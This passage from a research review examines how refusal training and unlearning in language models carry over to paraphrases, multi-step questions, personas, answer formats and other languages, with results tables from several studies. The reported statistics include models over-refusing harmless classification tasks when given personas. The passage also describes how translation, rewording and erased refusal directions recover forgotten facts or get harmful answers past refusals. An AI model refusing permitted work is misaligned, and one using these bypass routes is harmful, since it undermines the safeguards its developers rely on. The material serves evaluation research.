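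A model might also show no peak shift because it treats requests as members of categories. In *A Step-Function in Pigeons' Temporal Generalization in the Peak Shift Task* (1998), by Spetch and Cheng, training signals lasted either 2.52 or 5.67 seconds, and pigeons earned food for pecking after only one of these durations. In tests, they pecked at a high rate after every duration closer to the rewarded one and at a low rate after the rest, so their response rates had no peak that could shift. People behave similarly when they think in categories. In a further experiment in *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, peak shift disappeared when participants were told to see tilted lines as the hands of a clock.

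People who find a rule usually respond more strongly or accurately the further a stimulus is from the boundary, with no decline at the extremes. Livesey and McLaren saw this pattern emerge during a test. Their participants learned to sort two nearly identical greens, one slightly bluer and one yellower, but reached only about 67% accuracy. At first, their accuracy peaked a few steps beyond the training colors. As the test went on and they saw more obvious blues and yellows, accuracy came to rise steadily with distance from the boundary. In a second experiment, the same change occurred in people who had been unable to describe how the training colors differed.

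Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, produced both patterns by making a rule easier or harder to apply. People learned to sort pictures of nine circles that differed slightly in color and size, and were told to attend to either color or size. Accuracy rose steadily with distance in the group that could use its rule on every test picture, but showed a peak shift in the group that could use it on only half of them. In the second group, the gradient also depended on the previous picture. Accuracy tended to rise steadily with distance if the rule had applied to that picture, and to peak if it had not.

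By analogy, a model could refuse by rule where harm is obvious and by similarity where it is not. Averaging results across the two kinds of request would then hide both patterns. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) tested a similar possibility in people, that an average peak shift could come from subgroups using different rules, and found that people's gradients closely matched the rules they reported. An experimenter should therefore examine the results for each topic and each separately trained copy of the model before averaging them.

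A steady rise in refusals as requests become more harmful would not prove that a model follows a rule about harm, because bell-shaped tendencies to refuse and to answer can produce the same pattern. If refusals instead peaked at requests somewhat more harmful than the harmful training request and then declined, that would be evidence against such a rule, because a model that applied it consistently should not refuse the most harmful requests less often.

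## Rewording the same request

Testing reworded requests is a fairly direct way to find out whether a model's suppression depends on wording or on meaning.

A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the correct response the same. For example, a model should refuse to write an email that tricks bank customers, even if the request is reworded to ask for a notice in a bank's name. In unlearning, two questions are paraphrases if the same fact answers both.

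A change of format keeps the question but alters the form of the answer, for example from a sentence to one letter out of four. A multi-step question asks for something the model has to work out from the suppressed fact. For example, if a model has unlearned that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, asking which continent his country is on tests the same knowledge, but training never suppressed the answer "Europe".

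### Synonyms in human learning

People carry a learned response from a word to its synonyms. Boyle and colleagues taught participants that one word, such as "broth", came before a mild electric shock and that another, such as "assist", did not. The participants also learned a response that prevented the shock. They then saw synonyms of both words, such as "soup" and "help", without any shocks. After "soup", they expected a shock more strongly, showed a stronger skin response and tried to avoid the shock more often than after "help". "Broth" and "soup" look and sound different, so the fear must have spread through their meaning.

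Experiments from 2024 measured the distance between words by their emotional tone. People expected the trained outcome less the further a word was from the trained one, and the decline was roughly linear. This is a generalization gradient for words, although its straight shape depends on the scale as much as on the people. It also shows that learning can spread along a dimension other than synonymy, since words with a similar tone can have unrelated meanings.

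Before any refusal training or unlearning, a language model has also learned that "broth" and "soup" mean nearly the same thing. This information is therefore available during suppression, which may or may not use it.

### Asking for a forgotten fact in other words

In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning with five kinds of prompt about the same facts. The facts came from the 400 questions about 20 invented authors in the largest version of TOFU's forgetting task. Each fact had 11 prompts: the original question, one paraphrase, three indirect prompts that asked about the author in general, three prompts with part of the question missing, and three that told the model to reproduce the answer. This gave 4,400 answers per model.

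Yu and colleagues counted the replies that contained the exact true answer. They also measured word overlap, the share of the true answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. In the table, SimNPO is a version of negative preference optimization that doesn't compare the model with the original. PDU limits how much performance on the retain set may fall, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. Cascade is Yu and colleagues' own method.

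| Model | Word overlap, all five kinds | Word overlap, told to reproduce the answer | Exact answers, all five kinds | Exact answers, told to reproduce the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.445 | 0.589 | 9.27% | 17.75% |
| Never taught the facts | 0.304 | 0.360 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| SimNPO | 0.414 | 0.530 | 5.38% | 9.42% |
| PDU | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.35% | 1.00% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.268 | 0.311 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
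| RMU | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.62% | 1.50% |
| Cascade | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.10% | 0.25% |

Overlap can be high without any knowledge, because the true answers repeat much of the question. A model that had never seen the authors in the questions scored 0.304, which is higher than the 0.268 measured after negative preference optimization. Yu and colleagues take that 0.268 as a sign of partial recovery that exact matching misses. When asked about one author's father, a model unlearned with RMU wrongly replied that he was a software engineer. The reply had all but one of the words of the true answer, which was that he was a civil engineer. Cascade scores far lower mainly because it often makes the model decline to answer, and a refusal shares few words with any answer.

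Telling the models to reproduce the answer raised overlap by 0.144 before unlearning and by 0.056 in the model that was never taught the facts. After unlearning, the rise was 0.116 with SimNPO but only about 0.04 with negative preference optimization and RMU. Only with SimNPO, which had suppressed little to begin with, did the instruction clearly make the output reveal more of the answer.

The prompts have some flaws. One original question gives an author's birthday as 05/11/1991, which its paraphrase changes to November 5th, although the date could also mean May 11th. The indirect prompts name the author, so when the author's name is the fact to be forgotten, a model could appear to leak it by repeating it from the prompt.

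Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, tested models that had unlearned ten authors from the TOFU benchmark. They compared paraphrases with multi-step questions and with questions in a second language that asked for an English answer. Higher scores in the table mean better forgetting. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term. OFMU, their own method, alternates between forgetting and repairing the retained knowledge.

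| Method | Paraphrase | Multi-step question | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

For all six methods, suppression held up best under paraphrase, less well under multi-step questions and least well in a second language. But the gap between the last two is only 0.01 or 0.02, no larger than the variation between training runs.

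These scores are probably not on the same scale as the scores for the original questions, so comparing the two does not show how much a paraphrase weakens suppression. For the original questions, Asif and Amiri report a forget quality of 0.09 for negative preference optimization and practically zero for gradient ascent. If the scales were the same, rewording the questions would have made the models forget better, which is implausible.

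### Counting the worst wording

A model can appear to have forgotten a fact when results are averaged over wordings, even if one wording reliably recovers it. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. They wrote 100 questions about little-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, and made 15 paraphrases of each. They asked each paraphrase alone and again after three other questions with their answers. A second model judged whether any reply was correct.

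Asking reworded versions of a question, rather than a single version, raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43 percentage points. It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31 points, to 76%. Wording therefore affects whether a model can recall a fact, and part of the rise after unlearning is ordinary variation in recall.

Part of it may also come from the number of attempts. If a model has a probability p of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, the probability that it answers at least one of n wordings is

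1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of recovering the removed data, 15 wordings tried once each have a 54% chance of recovering it at least once, even though no wording is better than any other. For someone who wants private data removed, it makes no difference whether the data came back through a special wording or through luck. But to show that wording matters, an experimenter would have to compare 15 wordings, each asked once, with one wording asked 15 times.

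Several methods did well even by this strict standard. The unlearned models still answered 32% of the questions after SimNPO, 12% after RMU, 6% after negative preference optimization and 2% after gradient difference. Singh and colleagues' method, which trains the model to reply "No idea" while staying close to its original behavior elsewhere, reduced this to 0%. The resulting model gave refusals or nonsense in response to only 4.2% of the related questions it should have answered.

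The training data in this experiment included five paraphrases of every question by default, and the tests used different paraphrases. Varied examples may have widened the gradient, as with the detector dogs trained on mixtures. The low figures therefore show that suppression can carry over to new wordings when training includes several wordings, but they don't show whether it does after training on only one.

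In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) train models so that forgetting survives small changes to the models' parameters, but they point out that this alone does not protect against adversarial prompts.

### Questions that need several steps

A multi-step question tests whether the model can still use a fact that it no longer states. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six unlearning methods to three models and tested each with direct questions and six kinds of multi-step question. They defined forget quality as the share of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed,

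FQ = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

and calculated it separately for each kind of question. This allows for the fact that some kinds are harder even for a model that has forgotten nothing.

The table gives averages over the three models for direct questions and four of the other kinds. A chain question links two facts, as in the question about Louis Joseph's continent. An alias question uses another name for the same person or thing. An elimination question rules out some possible answers and asks for the one that is left. A backward question requires reasoning from a consequence that did not happen. Of the methods not yet described, the task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely words at the start of a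 sensitive answer, and attention shifting makes the model attend less to key words in the forget set.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Alias | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 47% | 38% | 19% | 76% |
| Negative preference optimization | 53% | 51% | 45% | 17% | 40% |
| Task vectors | 63% | 70% | 46% | 31% | 40% |
| PALU | 54% | 42% | 66% | 61% | 8% |
| RMU | 30% | 35% | 47% | 42% | 25% |
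| Attention shifting | 26% | 11% | 42% | 62% | 12% |

Across all 18 combinations of method and model, unlearning suppressed chain questions about as much as direct ones, removing an average of 43% of the accuracy on chain questions and 44% on direct questions. Suppression was weaker for chain questions in 10 combinations and stronger in 8. After Qian and colleagues applied techniques for recovering suppressed knowledge, chain questions brought back more of it than direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, but this result concerns the return of suppressed knowledge more than the effect of the question itself.

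Alias questions are the closest to paraphrases, since they ask for the same fact under another name. Suppression was weaker for them than for direct questions in 11 of the 18 combinations, including every one with task vectors. It was stronger in the other seven, sometimes by a wide margin. With RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, forget quality was 22% for direct questions and 82% for alias questions.

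The low figures for backward questions may not reflect serious leaks. In one published example, the model is told that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that X will not learn it, and must say what follows. A model that had forgotten everything about the Harry Potter books could still answer that X is not a student of Dumbledore, because this follows from the question alone. Gradient ascent had by far the highest forget quality on these questions, perhaps because it damaged the models' ability to reason.

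Elimination questions make guessing easier because they narrow the range of possible answers. Even a chain question may be guessable, since a model that has lost the fact about France might still guess from the name Louis Joseph that the person was European. Comparing a model only with itself before unlearning can't distinguish such guesses from retained knowledge, so an experimenter also needs a model that never learned the fact, as in the TOFU experiments.

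A single question misses knowledge that other wordings bring out. In Asif and Amiri's tests, multi-step questions and questions in another language weakened suppression somewhat more than paraphrases did. This order cannot be assumed to hold generally, because Qian and colleagues found that the effect of multi-step questions varies widely with the method and the type of reasoning.

### Refusals across wordings and formats

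Refusals can also depend on parts of a prompt that have little to do with the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models from 2023 and 2024 three harmless classification tasks. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is or how offensive it is. Most prompts began by telling the model to answer as one of 15 personas, which varied in gender, race, religion or disability. The instructions came in nine versions, combining three phrasings with three answer formats. One format let the model explain its answer, another asked for only a label, and the third also required it to choose one of the options.

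The researchers sampled ten combinations of persona and instructions for each text, because testing every combination would have taken too many model runs. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of the requests to rate politeness and 14.7% of the requests to rate offensiveness. Refusal rates for offensiveness ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87.4% for Llama 2 13B.

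Adding a persona made several models refuse the offensiveness task much more often.

| Model | Refused without a persona | Refused with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Under 0.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over the models and the two rating tasks, they ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. Any mention of race, not just of a minority race, seems to have made a refusal more likely, since a white persona had the second-highest rate, at 12.3%.

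Open-ended instructions led to more refusals than those that required a label. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also found that personas and instructions made less difference in more capable models, and that the choice of task and model mattered more. But Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models, so newer models were not always steadier.

Answer format also affects refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two open models' refusal rates on hazardous questions depended heavily on whether the questions were open-ended or multiple-choice. Experiments on the effect of wording should therefore keep the answer format fixed.

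### Measuring consistency

Refusal rates for different wordings do not show whether a model treats the same request consistently. If a model refuses 20% of requests in each of two wordings, it may be refusing the same requests in both or entirely different ones. Gondil's experiment comes closer to measuring consistency, since it shows how many requests a model refused in some wordings and answered in others.

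A low share of mixed results can still be misleading if the model rarely refuses. Suppose a model refuses each wording with probability r, whatever the request. The probability that it treats all three wordings alike is

r³ + (1 − r)³

If a model refuses each wording of a request at random with probability r, the chance that it refuses either all three wordings or none of them is 25% when r is 50%, but 94% when r is 2%. A model that randomly refuses 2% of harmless requests would therefore look very consistent. A better measure is the share of requests refused in every wording, out of those refused in at least one. This share is close to zero for the random model and 100% for a model that responds only to what the user is asking for.

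Some inconsistency has nothing to do with wording, since Jordan's models sometimes refused a request and then answered it when it was repeated word for word. To measure the effect of wording, an experimenter would have to both repeat and reword the same requests, then compare how often each approach gave mixed results.

### Surface form or apparent intent

A model that refuses a request in one wording but answers it in another seems to base its refusals on the words rather than the meaning. Kim and Kim found evidence for this in models trained on stock refusals, where the influential words in a request were often irrelevant to its meaning.

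But a paraphrase can also change what the user seems to want. The original request about the bank customers contains the word "tricks", which makes the fraud explicit. The rewording asks for a notice in a bank's name, which a bank employee might conceivably request, so a careful person would also be less sure about refusing it. If a model refuses the original more often than the rewording, it may be responding to the weaker evidence of harm in the rewording, as signal detection theory would predict, and not just to the change of words.

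This reply also applies to some of the persona results. Asking a model to rate offensiveness as a Black person invites it to speak for a group, and one reason the models gave for refusing was that an AI has no personal opinions. The reply applies less well to judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a persona should make no difference. Most models rarely refused this task, but Llama 2 13B refused it 12.6% of the time when given a persona.

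Unlearning provides a cleaner test, because rewording a question about the date of a battle does not hide or reveal harmful intent. If suppression depended only on the fact in question, every paraphrase that the original model could answer should fail equally often after unlearning. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that this is not true of all methods. After SimNPO, the model could still answer at least one wording of the question for 32% of the facts. The results are also evidence against the idea that suppression depends only on wording. After negative preference optimization, the model failed every version of the question for 94% of the facts, including wordings that it had not seen in training.

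For refusals, researchers can separate the two explanations by having people rate how harmful the user's aim seems in each wording before testing the model. If wordings with equal ratings still get different refusal rates, apparent intent cannot explain the difference. If the refusal rate follows the ratings, and word overlap with the training requests does not help predict it, the model is responding to apparent intent, and it fails on paraphrases partly because they change how harmful the aim seems.

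## Translating the request

Translating a request keeps its meaning but replaces nearly all of its words, so it is a stricter test than paraphrasing of whether suppression depends on wording.

Grégoire and Greening (2020) taught bilingual people to fear a word in one of their languages, and the fear carried over to the word's translation in the other. But García-Palacios and colleagues (2018) found that threat instructions had weaker effects when people received them in a foreign language.

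Language models show something similar. Suppression in one language usually has some effect in others, but the effect ranges from nearly complete to none.

### Teaching, unlearning and asking in different languages

Three languages matter in multilingual unlearning: the one the model learned a fact in, the one it unlearned the fact in, and the one a user asks about it in. Xiang and colleagues varied all three. They translated the questions about TOFU's invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B in each of the five languages. Each copy then unlearned two authors in one language. They repeated the unlearning with five different pairs of authors.

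They chose these languages to separate the effect of language family from the effect of script. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither.

The table shows results for questions asked in the language in which the model learned the facts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure whether the answers match the true ones in meaning.

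| Facts taught in | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in English | In German | In Turkish | In Russian | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning always worked best in the language in which the facts were taught, where it removed almost all of them. When done in another language, its effect varied widely. Scores on facts taught in Turkish fell 55 points after unlearning in English, but scores on facts taught in Chinese did not fall after unlearning in any other language.

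Xiang and colleagues conclude that language family and script both matter. Script seems to matter more. Unlearning in English had a large effect on facts taught in German and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, and a small one on facts taught in Russian. Family alone would predict a larger effect for Russian than for Turkish, because Russian is related to English and Turkish is not. The evidence that family matters is the difference between Russian (−10) and Chinese (0), which is small given margins of error of 3 and 7 points.

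After unlearning in a different language from the taught one, scores for the retained authors in the taught language fell by at most 2 points, so the 55-point drop does not reflect a general loss of knowledge in Turkish.

### Why low starting scores say little

The table leaves out questions in languages the model was not taught in, because most of those scores were low before any unlearning. Across the five Qwen models, they ranged from 4 to 16. The model taught in English scored 10 on Turkish questions, and unlearning in English lowered this by 4 points. Because the score could not have fallen by more than 10, this drop can't be compared fairly with the 55 points lost by the model taught in Turkish. A change of 4 points is also hard to tell from noise with only 40 questions about the two authors.

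Despite the low scores, the English-taught model could often find the fact when asked in another language but failed to express it in that language. When Xiang and colleagues asked it questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. For questions in the other three languages, the gain was 27 to 30 points.

This helps explain why unlearning in English removed more than half of the Turkish-taught model's score in Turkish, even though the model scored only 11 on English questions. If English and Turkish questions lead to the same stored fact, training on the English ones can affect both. Unlearning also tended to transfer more in language pairs with larger gains from the instruction (a correlation of 0.50).

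Gemma2-9B, the other model in the study, started with higher scores. After learning the facts only in English, it scored 86 on German questions and 47 on Russian ones. Unlearning in English lowered these scores by 73 and 40 points, about 85% of each. This may be the most relevant case for a developer whose model learned something only from English documents. Gemma could answer in German only because what it learned in English had carried over, and unlearning in English removed most of that ability too. However, the Gemma figures come from a single run.

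### Facts known in every language

The problem is harder when a model has learned the same facts in many languages, as it would for a famous person. Xiang and colleagues also taught one copy of Qwen the same facts in all five languages, which raised every starting score to at least 92. Unlearning in English then lowered the German score by 45 points, the Turkish by 49, the Russian by 19 and the Chinese by 8, so the model kept about half of the knowledge in German and Turkish and most of it in Russian and Chinese.

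In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with Aya-Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. They trained it on TOFU in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, and then had it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. They mainly measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

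| Model | Probability in English | Average in the other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference, in English | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient difference with a penalty for drift | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Negative preference optimization, in English | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Never taught the two authors | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly in the language where it was trained. That describes the results for negative preference optimization well, but with the other two methods, the probability fell by about half on average in languages not used for unlearning. The drop varied widely by language. With plain gradient difference, the probability fell to 0.24 in French but only to 0.86 in Hindi.

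They also compared transfer with three measures of the distance between languages, taken from a database of linguistic features. Difference in syntax was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, so it accounted for at most 16% of the variation between pairs. Differences in the sounds that languages use predicted transfer less well.

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested the effect of script by writing Hindi questions both in their usual script and in Latin letters. Unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters, and they found a similar pattern for Chinese. Since the vocabulary and grammar are the same in both versions, how closely the language is related to English cannot explain the difference. Most of the methods they tested failed in languages other than the one used for unlearning or badly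 damaged the model. The exception was their own method, which looks for the directions in the model's parameters that encode the forget set and removes them.

Unlearning in several languages at once helps forgetting spread to other languages. When Xiang and colleagues' five-language Qwen model unlearned in English, Chinese and Russian together, its German score fell by 84 points and its Turkish score by 75, although neither language was in the forget set. Lizzo and Heck also found better forgetting in a held-out language when the model unlearned in all the others. The variety of languages may broaden the gradient update, but a forget set in three languages also has three times as many examples, and neither experiment separated the effects of variety and quantity.

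### When retained knowledge disappears in other languages

Unlearning can also spread too far. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by pairing each fact to be forgotten with a closely matching fact to be kept. For example, a model might have to forget facts about Hurricane Helene while keeping the same kinds of facts about Hurricane Milton. The researchers chose events that happened after Llama 3.1 8B was released, taught the model both sets of facts in ten languages, and then applied six unlearning methods in each language separately.

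The table gives word overlap with the true answers for four of the methods, averaged over the ten languages used for unlearning. The aim was for the model to forget the targeted facts in every language.

| Model | Targeted facts, language of unlearning | Targeted facts, other languages | Retained facts, language of unlearning | Retained facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
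| Never taught the targeted facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

On average, every method brought overlap in languages other than the one used for unlearning below 0.21, which is lower than in the model that never learned the facts. Shao and colleagues nevertheless call the forgetting incomplete, because overlap was higher in those languages than in the language used for unlearning. Models did retain knowledge for some pairs of languages. For example, overlap on English questions was 0.52 after unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference.

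The last two columns show a more serious problem. After negative preference optimization, the model kept nearly all of the facts it was meant to retain in the language of unlearning, but lost about half of them, measured by overlap, in the other languages. Testing only in the language of unlearning would have missed this loss.

A likely cause is that the retain set was only in the language of unlearning. In that language, its questions served as contrast examples that showed the model which hurricane to forget. The model had no such examples in the other nine languages, so it could forget both hurricanes in those.

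But Xiang and colleagues also used a retain set in the language used for unlearning, and they found almost no such loss. The size of the task may explain the difference. Their models had to forget two authors out of 200, whereas Shao and colleagues' models had to forget as many facts as they kept. The two studies also used different methods.

In a second version of the experiment, the goal was to make the model forget facts in one language but still know them in the others, and no method achieved this. Overlap on the targeted facts in the other languages fell from 0.81 to at most 0.18. Overlap also fell on the facts the model was meant to retain. After negative preference optimization in Arabic, it was 0.60 in Arabic and averaged 0.03 in the other nine languages.

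### One-way transfer

Unlearning in English removed 41 points from facts taught in German, but unlearning in German removed only 17 from facts taught in English. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali left an overlap of 0.52 in English, while doing so in English left 0.01 in Bengali.

No single distance between languages can produce such results. Let T(A→B) be the amount of suppression that spreads from language A to language B. If it depends only on distance, then

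T(A→B) = g(d(A, B))

where g is the generalization gradient. Since distance is the same in both directions, T(A→B) must then equal T(B→A), whatever the shape of g and whichever scale supplies the distance.

The simplest repair gives each language a source strength, s, which measures how powerfully training in that language affects the model:

T(A→B) = s(A) · g(d(A, B))

When we divide the transfer in one direction by the transfer in the other, the distance cancels:

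T(A→B) / T(B→A) = s(A) / s(B)

So the ratios for different pairs must be consistent with each other. If English is twice as strong a source as German, and German is three times as strong as Turkish, then transfer from English to Turkish must be six times as strong as transfer from Turkish to English.

The copy of Gemma that learned the facts in all five languages allows a rough check of the formula. Measured as a share of the starting score, transfer from English to German was 1.2 times the reverse, and transfer from German to Turkish was 3.0 times the reverse, so the formula predicts a ratio of about 3.6 between English and Turkish. The actual ratio was 6.1. Unlearning in English cut the Turkish score by 76 points, while unlearning in Turkish cut the English score by 14. The formula predicted the right direction but underestimated the size of the difference, and with a single run we can't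 tell whether the formula is wrong or the error is due to chance.

Some of the asymmetry may come from the experiment's design. The two models behind the 41-point and 17-point figures had learned the facts in different languages, and facts taught in German might have been easier to disturb. The asymmetry could be chance in the copy of Qwen taught in all five languages, where unlearning in English cut the German score by 45 points (±14) and unlearning in German cut the English score by 39 (±11).

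The formula also can't separate the strength of a source language from the resistance of a target language. If each language had a resistance as well as a strength, the ratios would still have to be consistent with one another, but they would depend on both.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that how strong a source a language is depends on how much text the model saw in it before any of this training. Multilingual models may do much of their processing in a shared space organized around a dominant language, usually English, so that changes made through that language reach the others. Lizzo and Heck also found that forgetting tended to spread better from English to other languages than from other languages to English.

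In Farashah and colleagues' figures, whether unlearning spreads more strongly to English or from English depends partly on the unlearning method. With the drift penalty, it spread more strongly to English in all nine pairs that included English. For example, unlearning in Russian left 20% of the original probability in English, while unlearning in English left 38% in Russian. With negative preference optimization, unlearning spread more strongly from English in seven of the nine pairs, though mostly by small amounts. A developer therefore can't assume that how strongly unlearning spreads from a language is a fixed property of that language.

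### Refusal training in English

Translating a harmful request can also get it past a model's refusals. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave harmful answers to the same requests in different languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests in English, 12.5% in Chinese, 19.2% in Korean, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili. The gap was much smaller for Gemma 2 9B, whose rate was no higher than 6.7% in any of these languages.

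Such comparisons don't show how far refusal training spreads, because the developers may have trained on refusals in several languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) controlled the language of training. They built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages, with refusals to train on and 1,400 test requests in each language. They took two published Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other people had removed by erasing the refusal direction, and trained both on 2,889 English requests using direct preference optimization.

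The table gives the share of test requests that received a harmful answer, for six of the languages.

| Language of the request | 8B model, refusals erased | 8B, after English training | 70B model, refusals erased | 70B, after English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
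| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |

In the study by Krasnodębska and colleagues, training in English alone eliminated most harmful answers in the six languages with fewer resources, 87% of the larger model's and 94% of the smaller one's. They conclude that English training is not enough, which is fair for the larger model. It still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests in those languages, compared with 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model did slightly better in them after English training than after training in all 12 (3.3% against 6.0%), even though the 12-language training used 12 times as many examples.

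They also trained separate copies of the 8B model in each language. Suppression again carried over better from English than from most other languages. After training in English, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, but after training in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35.0% of English requests. The starting rates differed, but English training still cut the rate of harmful answers in Latvian by 89%, while Latvian training cut the rate in English by only 53%.

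More surprisingly, English training worked better on Latvian requests than Latvian training did (6.2% against 8.1%). The same was true of Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian. This is very different from Xiang and colleagues' unlearning results, where the language of the original teaching always worked best. A gradient that peaks at the training language can describe this pattern only if training in some languages has a much stronger effect overall than training in others.

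Suppression sometimes spread well between related languages. After training in Spanish, 1.9% of answers in Portuguese were harmful, and after training in Portuguese, 2.1% of answers in Spanish were. But after training in Latvian, the rate was 18.0% in Lithuanian, Latvian's closest living relative, and only 12.3% in French, which had started from a higher rate.

These figures may not reflect the normal reach of English refusal training, for three reasons. First, both models had been through refusal training before someone erased its effects. A few thousand English examples may have restored a response that the models had already learned to give in many languages, which is easier than extending a new response to other languages.

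The training data also contained no harmless requests with normal answers. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, training on refusals alone made a model refuse almost everything that resembled the harmful requests. If the models had become more likely to refuse in general, they would have given fewer harmful answers in all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked the models' general knowledge and fluency, but they would have needed to count refusals of harmless requests in each language to detect such a change.

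After English training, the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in that language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English to refuse a request, the user might not understand the refusal.

### Do all languages share one refusal direction?

The breadth of the transfer would make sense if a model used one mechanism to refuse in every language. Wang and colleagues (2025) argued for something close to this, that the refusal direction is universal across languages in which the model reliably refuses. They extracted the refusal direction described by Arditi and colleagues from English prompts, then erased it while models responded to harmful requests in other languages. The models stopped refusing in those languages, and erasing directions extracted from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had the same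 effect.

Only Yoruba was clearly low-resource among their 14 languages. Ivanova (2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model's ordinary refusal rates on harmful requests already varied widely: 95.1% in English, 75.3% in Belarusian, 38.5% in Yoruba, 12.1% in Bashkir and 8.0% in Tajik.

Ivanova took a refusal direction from each of four languages and erased it while the model answered requests in all four. The table gives the refusal rates on English requests.

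| Direction erased | Harmful English requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| English | Close to 0% |
| Belarusian | 7% |
| Tajik | 67% |
| Bashkir | 94% |

The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one, while the Bashkir direction did almost nothing. In Bashkir, the model's activity barely differs between harmful and harmless requests, so a direction computed from that difference may be mostly noise.

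Testing the directions on Bashkir and Tajik requests is harder, because the model refused so few of them to begin with. Ivanova handles this by dividing the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible,

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

By this measure, the Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no effect, or the opposite of the expected effect, even in their own languages. But the denominator is only 0.12 for Bashkir and 0.08 for Tajik, so small changes in compliance produce large values. For example, a fall from 88% to 72% in Bashkir gives a value of −1.30. The English results are better evidence that these directions are weak.

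Adding the English direction had clearer effects. It raised the refusal rate from about 75% to 99% in Belarusian, from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse harmful requests in Tajik, but these requests seem to rarely activate the direction on their own.

Measurements inside other models point the same way. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they computed a vector r by Arditi and colleagues' method, then calculated how much of the English vector was present in it:

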